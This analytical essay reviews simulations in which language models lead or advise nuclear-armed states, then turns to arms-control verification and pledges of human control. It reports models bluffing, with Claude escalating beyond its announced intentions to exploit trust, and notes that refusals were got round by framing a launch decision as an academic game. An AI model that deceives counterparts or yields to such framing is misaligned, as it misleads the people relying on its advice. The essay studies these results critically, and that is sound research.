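Language models may soon help a president estimate how many of a rival's missiles survived an attack, or how the rival will respond to a threat. American forces have already used one, Claude, in the system that proposed targets in Iran. Since 2024, researchers have placed such models in simulated crises to see what they choose.

These experiments can show how a model might reason as an adviser or planner and whether its advice depends on the wording of the question, but not how states behave. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models produce data only on those models, whereas ordinary wargames produce data on human judgement because people play the leaders.

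Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario changed their choices. The game had no nuclear options, but it compared models with people, which the main nuclear studies since then have not done.

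### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

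In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had arranged as an escalation ladder. Each action had a score, but the models saw only its description.

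| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mainly on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
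| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Payne also gave any action scoring 125 or more a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that took the action knew the change was accidental.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

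In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or more, which Payne counts as nuclear use. In 16, at least one side reached 850 or more. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
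| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions within 50 points of its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The figure of 20 games probably overstates how willing the models were to use nuclear weapons. The ladder ranks a threat against cities above a strike on a military target, so a model could pass 450 on it without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

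Accidents also raised the totals. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that there were 46 accidents, which could only make an action more escalatory. Three games ended in an attack on cities, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen level 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000, the level for an attack on cities. Including accidents is a reasonable way to study how leaders respond to mistakes, but their results should not count as evidence of what a model prefers. In these two cases the game ended immediately, so neither side could respond.

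A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would reach it. According to the LessWrong post, no model chose such an action in more than 11% of its moves.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting positions, which they did in about 7% of moves. This finding doesn't depend on accidents or on how Payne ranks threats, but under his rules a model that conceded lost territory, and it gained nothing by keeping the peace.

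Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, who backed down after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. Determining whether the threats had any effect would require comparing these figures with how often opponents backed down after ordinary moves.

### Bluffs, forecasts and deadlines

Claude usually did roughly what it had announced when it chose an action below 200, but it went further than announced 70% of the time when it chose one between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's text supports this interpretation in at least one case, quoted in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), where it planned a dramatic escalation because the opponent probably expected restraint.

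The percentages are weaker evidence. Two actions count as matching if they are within 50 points of each other, so a state that announces a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sends troops across the border (50 points) counts as honest. Part of the pattern also comes from sorting moves by the action chosen, because a very severe action is more likely to exceed what the model announced.

The forecasts matter more when a model advises a leader. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. In Ellsberg's framework, an adviser with Gemini's error would raise a leader's estimate of *q*, the probability that the rival is about to attack. But the models were predicting other models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would predict a human leader.

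Deadlines changed behaviour the most. Twelve games had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its six games without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself), but in all eight with one. Even if that game is counted once, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

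The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, each leader was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even in this scenario. That supports his interpretation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

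### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put models in a role closer to an adviser's. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation and 25 each are about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another state from building them. In one escalation scenario, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to recommend what the state should do.

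The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and extra sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. The benchmark measures how often a model chooses each option. It has no correct answers, and every scenario has equal weight.

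In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Claude never recommended a nuclear attack, and each of the other models did so in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of their answers. A model choosing at random among the five options would have picked a nuclear threat or attack 40% of the time.

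Restraint in a crisis did not predict support for arms control. Claude recommended nuclear options less often than most of the other models, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of them. Rejection rates ranged from 41% for ERNIE to 72% for GLM. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in about 99% of answers or more. When another state was trying to build them, the models mostly preferred moderate measures, such as sabotage, or no action.

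The wording of the prompts may have affected these results. Every prompt about building nuclear weapons included an official's opinion, typically that this would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every arms-control prompt also included one, and in the published example the official warns that rivals could gain an advantage. The researchers tested no versions without these opinions for comparison. When they added "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Some of the apparent opposition to arms control may therefore have come from giving models only two options.

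The researchers tested the effect of wording in the escalation scenarios by adding one sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options rose from 16% to 24%, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM each rose by about four percentage points. The other five models showed no clear change.

The choice of country made more difference. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, since some states threaten early nuclear use. But if a military staff used these models to play North Korea in an exercise, it would face an opponent that threatened nuclear war about three times as often as the same models playing the United States.

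A model's advice could also change when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore often get it by asking again.

### Why GPT-5.2 gives such different results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a much simpler decision. Each model advises the only state with nuclear weapons, one move before the end of a game. Launching guarantees victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate. The prompt says the state's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians.

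GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real state in a crisis | Less than 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a state competing for territory | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Loses if it has less territory at the end | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Can win at once without retaliation | 93% to 100% of answers |

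The rows are not strictly comparable, because Payne's count covers whole games and can include threats, and Touchent set the model to reason only briefly. But the results differ by much more than these differences in method can explain. GPT-5.2 has no single tendency to use nuclear weapons that a researcher could measure once and apply to a real crisis.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with English prompts, it launched 93% of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

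### Goals, training texts and human players

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the goals in these games cause much of the escalation. They gave models a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let them set their own goals. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so the goals are not the only possible reason their results differ from his.

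Payne's rules reward escalation, so a model that escalates may simply be playing well. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides attacked each other's cities in the same turn. A state that attacked alone could win before its opponent had a turn to retaliate. In Ellsberg's terms, the expected loss from striking first, *F*, could be zero, which no real leader could count on.

But the rules cannot explain all of the models' behavior, because they were the same for all three. GPT-5.2 never went above 125 in 40 turns against itself. When Claude played itself, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes by turn 5, and the game ended in seven turns. Payne uses such differences to answer a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models. The differences suggest that a model's training matters as well as its instructions.

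Panda and Reddie think the training texts encourage escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they rarely publish their private doubts. Other texts could have the opposite effect. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing and films about Hiroshima's legacy may explain the restraint in Japanese. No one has tested either explanation directly, and strategy books alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues.

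Models may also answer differently because the prompt describes a game. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them answered once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In a real crisis, a staff officer might get a refusal, or might get around it by presenting the decision as a game.

Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. That is a good reason to study them, but people can ignore a machine's advice as well as trust it too much, and his games do not show whether a human would have followed the models' advice because the models played the leaders themselves.

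The comparison with humans is weak too. Payne contrasts his results with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but people playing his game might also use nuclear weapons, since nobody would die. League and Dawson note that people are more inclined to act in games than in reality. Jensen and colleagues did not compare models with humans because experts disagree so much that the comparison would have required answers from many people. They recommend collecting those answers next.

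### Experiments that would say more about real risk

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. They would assign the model a goal in some runs and let it choose its own in others. They would also vary whether the model picks from a list of moves or writes its own. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations, researchers could estimate the rate of nuclear use in each to within about ten percentage points. Adding a deadline to half of the runs, without changing the story, would also test Payne's most important result.

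To find out whether a model makes war more likely, researchers would have to include people in the experiment. They could give teams of officers the same crisis, randomly assign some teams an AI adviser, and compare the teams' decisions. This would be expensive. If 20% of teams without the adviser and 30% of teams with it made a nuclear threat, a study would need about 290 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

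Historical crises are a cheaper source of human decisions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices with those governments made in superpowers' territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. But a model's training data may include how those crises ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

The benchmark's 76 escalation scenarios may be the most practical starting point, because an officer can answer one alone in a few minutes. Researchers could first show half of the officers a model's recommendation, and deliberately make some recommendations bad to see who notices. They would have to repeat the study as models change, since developers have already replaced all the models used in these experiments.

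## Verifying arms limits and human control of nuclear weapons

Satellites and software that could help an attacker find missile launchers can also help a government check whether a rival is keeping an arms-control agreement, which is called verification. States have decades of experience verifying limits on missiles, and AI should make parts of that work cheaper, but they have almost no experience verifying a promise that a person, rather than a computer, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

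### How states check an arms limit

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries checked these limits in several ways:

- **Declarations.** Twice a year, each side told the other how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had and where they were based. It also reported changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
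- **Inspections.** Up to 18 times a year, inspectors could visit a base at short notice and choose a missile. Their hosts then opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.
- **Satellites.** Each side watched the other from space, and both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide weapons from them.

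Declarations make lies easier to expose, because an inspector who finds a missile with a serial number that doesn't match the declaration has evidence of a violation without having to count every missile in Russia.

The result also depends on the counting rules. Experts estimate that each country has about 1,700 deployed warheads, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). That exceeds the treaty's limit of 1,550 but does not prove cheating, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

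The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its "safeguards" are meant to detect whether a country diverts uranium or plutonium from civilian use. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

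### What remained after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of its verification had stopped years earlier. Inspections ended in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, although both countries said they still respected the limits. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that the State Department estimated shortly before the expiry that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits. Satellites and other intelligence can evidently support such an estimate for some years, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so the estimate becomes less certain the longer inspectors stay away.

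Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Trump's spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries would observe the old terms in the meantime. The United States wants China to join the next treaty, and Russia says it should also cover Britain and France. China refuses to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. Talks had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

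The two countries still have their satellites, and on the day the treaty expired they agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. They also warn each other of long-range missile tests under a 1988 agreement, which Russia said in 2023 it would keep observing. None of these measures limits the number of weapons. The IAEA's safeguards continue under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

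### What AI can add

The simplest use of AI in verification is to select satellite images for a person to check. In a 2017 test, researchers at the University of Missouri had image-recognition software search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. People who checked only the places it picked out took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for a search without it. Both methods were about 90% accurate.

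The task suited the software because such sites stay in one place and often have a distinctive layout. A single launcher under netting can be moved and lacks such a layout. States also seldom provide images of their own violations for training, so 90% accuracy on known sites is weak evidence of how often the software would catch a violation.

Other programs compare pictures of the same place over time to detect new roads, fences or freshly dug earth. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California studied commercial satellite images and found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Chinese desert. Software could now run such a search across a whole country every week. It would have to filter out snow, shadows and ordinary building sites, which change a picture just as much.

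A thousand safeguards cameras, each taking one picture every ten minutes, would produce 144,000 pictures a day, nearly all of them showing a room in which nothing happens. If software correctly dismissed 99.9% of these, reviewers would have only 144 left to check. Older programs flag any movement, including a worker walking past, whereas a machine-learning program can be trained to recognize a fuel container. The time saved is worthwhile only if the program almost never dismisses a picture of a container leaving the room.

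Language models can also search company records, scientific papers, job advertisements and shipping data in many languages. A laboratory that suddenly hires specialists in uranium metal may have an innocent reason, but the IAEA can ask about it. A mistaken lead wastes some of an inspector's time but does not start a war, so AI is useful here even when it is often wrong.

Satellites could replace some inspections if the country being watched cooperated. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have proposed a system in which states would, for example, open a silo at an agreed time so that the other side could photograph it from space. The 1991 START treaty similarly let either side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to open the roofs of its garages and park its mobile launchers outside. This works well for counting launchers, but the warheads stay hidden inside the missile's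 nose cone. A treaty without inspectors might therefore have to limit launchers instead of warheads.

### Why verification is easier than targeting

Suppose one satellite pass has a 10% chance of finding a hidden launcher. The attacker described in the earlier section on finding nuclear forces could do very little with such a poor sensor, but a treaty monitor can keep looking. If *p* is the chance of success in each look and the *n* looks are independent:

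*chance of finding it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a monitor has a 10% chance of finding a hidden launcher on each independent look, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding it within 20 looks. Larger-scale cheating is easier to detect because the monitor needs to find only one of the hidden launchers.

| Number of looks | Chance of finding a single hidden launcher | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
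|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | More than 99.9% |

At one look a week, 20 looks take less than five months. That is usually soon enough for verification, since a few extra launchers make little difference between countries with hundreds of missiles. To destroy all ten launchers, an attacker has to know where they all are at the same moment, and the same sensor has a one in ten billion chance of finding all ten in a single look. A sighting from last month is still evidence that a launcher exists, but it doesn't help the attacker because the launcher has since moved.

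These figures hold only if the looks are independent. If a launcher never leaves its tunnel, 20 satellite passes are no more likely to find it than one. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so a crew can stay inside whenever a satellite is due overhead. Surprise inspections and a mixture of cameras and radar make hiding harder. A crew that never drives its launcher outside also gets little practice.

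A monitor who identifies a launcher in an image must also determine whether it violates the treaty. If a country may have 100 launchers, a photograph of one on a forest road does not by itself show a violation. It becomes evidence of one if the launcher is outside the area where the treaty allows it, or if all 100 declared launchers are on display elsewhere at the time. Better image recognition cannot replace the declarations and displays that make such a comparison possible.

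### Reassuring a rival without helping it to aim

A network that tracked every launcher continuously would be very effective for verifying a treaty, but it would also reveal the launchers' locations to an attacker. States can reduce this danger by delaying when they share the data. Day-old data is good enough for counting launchers, but a launcher driving at 60 km/h could have moved more than 1,000 kilometres since it was collected. Submarines are easier to verify because monitors can count them in port without following them at sea.

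Delaying the release of location data can protect launchers only when the country being observed supplies the data, because no government will agree to receive pictures from its own satellites a day late. Repeated displays of launchers also show a rival which roads and shelters they use, and the rival could use close-up photographs from an inspection to train targeting software. These risks are greater for a country with few weapons than for one with thousands. China says it refuses talks because its arsenal is small, but a small arsenal also makes secrecy about locations more valuable.

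Limits on weapons would still matter if sensors became much better. An agreement could cap the number of warheads able to reach a rival's launchers quickly, which would make knowing the launchers' locations less useful. Verifying that cap would mean counting missiles, an old and fairly well-understood problem.

### False accusations and fake evidence

Looking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose monitors have a 1% chance of mistaking something harmless for a hidden launcher each time they look. Over 20 looks, an honest country has an 18% chance of triggering at least one alarm. If monitors start with a 5% suspicion that the country is hiding one launcher, a single alarm should raise this only to about 21%.

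If monitors waited for a second alarm before flagging a country, they would wrongly flag only 2% of honest countries in 20 looks, and the chance that a flagged country was cheating would rise to 67%. They would catch only 66% of cheats instead of 90%, but they could recover most of that loss by watching for a few more months, and they could also request an inspection. A warning officer with minutes to decide can do neither. As with repeated checks on suspected dissidents, waiting for a second alarm doesn't help if the software misidentifies the same water tower every week.

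Even a correct accusation may convince nobody if the accuser keeps the evidence secret. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the American diplomat Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear explosive tests. KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start soon* (2026) reports that China denied it. Such disputes are hard to settle from outside because a small underground explosion can look much like a small earthquake or a mining blast. An AI program's confidence score would not settle them either, because the accused government can reply that its accuser built the program.

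People can also fake the evidence. AI can generate a satellite picture of a missile base that does not exist, and a country can camouflage a real base or fill it with decoys. IAEA cameras attach a digital signature to each picture, which reveals any later change to the file but not whether someone put a photograph of a full storeroom in front of the lens, so inspectors still need seals, measurements and occasional visits. To check satellite pictures, a monitor can buy images of the same site from two companies or compare optical and radar images.

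Many countries would have to rely on somebody else's satellites and software. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. A country that depends on such a supplier could lose its means of verification just as a dispute began. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite agency to give all countries access to satellite images, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. The IAEA already buys commercial images for its own work, so a shared service for treaty monitoring would be a smaller step today.

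### Pledges that humans will decide

The American promise to keep a human "in the loop" dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which Vaddi considers a success by the standards of US-China arms control, though he doesn't call it an agreement.

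The statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American promise also covers actions critical to informing the president.

American law adds a little to the 2022 promise, which a new president can withdraw. The defence act for 2025 states that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it sets no penalty. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

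On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that bar these systems from starting decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also supports research on AI for verifying disarmament. The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear state voted for it. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and nuclear-armed North Korea were among the nine opponents, according to the United Nations.

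 France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States cast the remaining five votes against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, collects several of the governments' reasons for voting against the resolution. Given those reasons, a vote against it is poor evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch.

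| State | Vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Made the 2022 promise; objected that the text left out AI's benefits for command systems |
| Britain | Against | Made a similar promise; same objection |
| France | Against | Made a similar promise; same objection |
| Russia | Against | Wanted the nuclear states to discuss the issue among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Affirmed human control in 2024; reasoning similar to that of the other nuclear states |
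| India | Abstained | Says humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Said the text missed risks outside command systems and differences between states |
| Israel | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | A 2022 law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system |

The North Korean law may mean that officers, not a computer, would launch the weapons under standing orders. India stated its position at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

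The American objection reflects a disagreement about AI's role in the rest of the command system. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and will greatly help early warning, as long as the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States also objects more broadly to international rules. It opposed a separate resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

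In June 2026, diplomats held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

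### Checking a promise about software

Inspectors can count missiles because they are large and take months to build. Software is harder to verify because an engineer can copy it in seconds and replace it as soon as the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint could show that a computer still runs the version inspectors examined last year, but not that the state has no other computer running a different one. Nuclear states are also unlikely to let rivals inspect their command networks, because the inspections could reveal information useful for a cyberattack.

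Even full access to the software would not be enough to verify human control. Nobody can reliably tell from a machine-learning model's code and parameters how it will behave in a crisis unlike any in its training data. Whether a person really decides also depends on things outside the computer, such as how much time an officer has and what other information he receives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it is unclear what meaningful human control is if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must. The American promise of human control does not rule out such a role for AI. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

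States could check some of what surrounds the software instead:

- **Procedures.** A state could let foreign observers watch an exercise in which two people have to open sealed codes and turn keys. A switch that no computer can operate is easier to inspect than a program. The visit would show that the human step exists, but could not exclude a hidden way around it.
- **Fail-safe reviews.** These are regular, independent reviews of how a country's nuclear systems might allow accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to include AI in them, because older reviews could assume that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A government could publish the questions its reviewers asked without publishing the weaknesses they found.
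- **Exchanges of information.** Governments could tell each other which tasks they will never give to AI, how many independent sensors must confirm an attack, and how they train officers to question a machine.

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings without limiting weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites a political declaration on responsible military AI that sixty countries have endorsed, but China and Russia have not. He also suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which would create a forum for countries to share information about the military AI systems they deploy. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the American and Soviet navies rules for dangerous encounters and a regular meeting to discuss them. If an uncrewed American vessel strayed towards a Chinese submarine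 base, for example, officers on both sides would already know whom to call and what kind of malfunction to ask about.

A promise of human control may also need less checking than a limit on warheads. Extra warheads can give a country an advantage over its rival even if they are kept secret, but a secret automated launch system mostly endangers the country that has it, because it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The main exceptions are governments that doubt their weapons would survive an attack, which Horowitz expects to be tempted by automation. Measures that make their weapons more likely to survive would also make their promises easier to believe.
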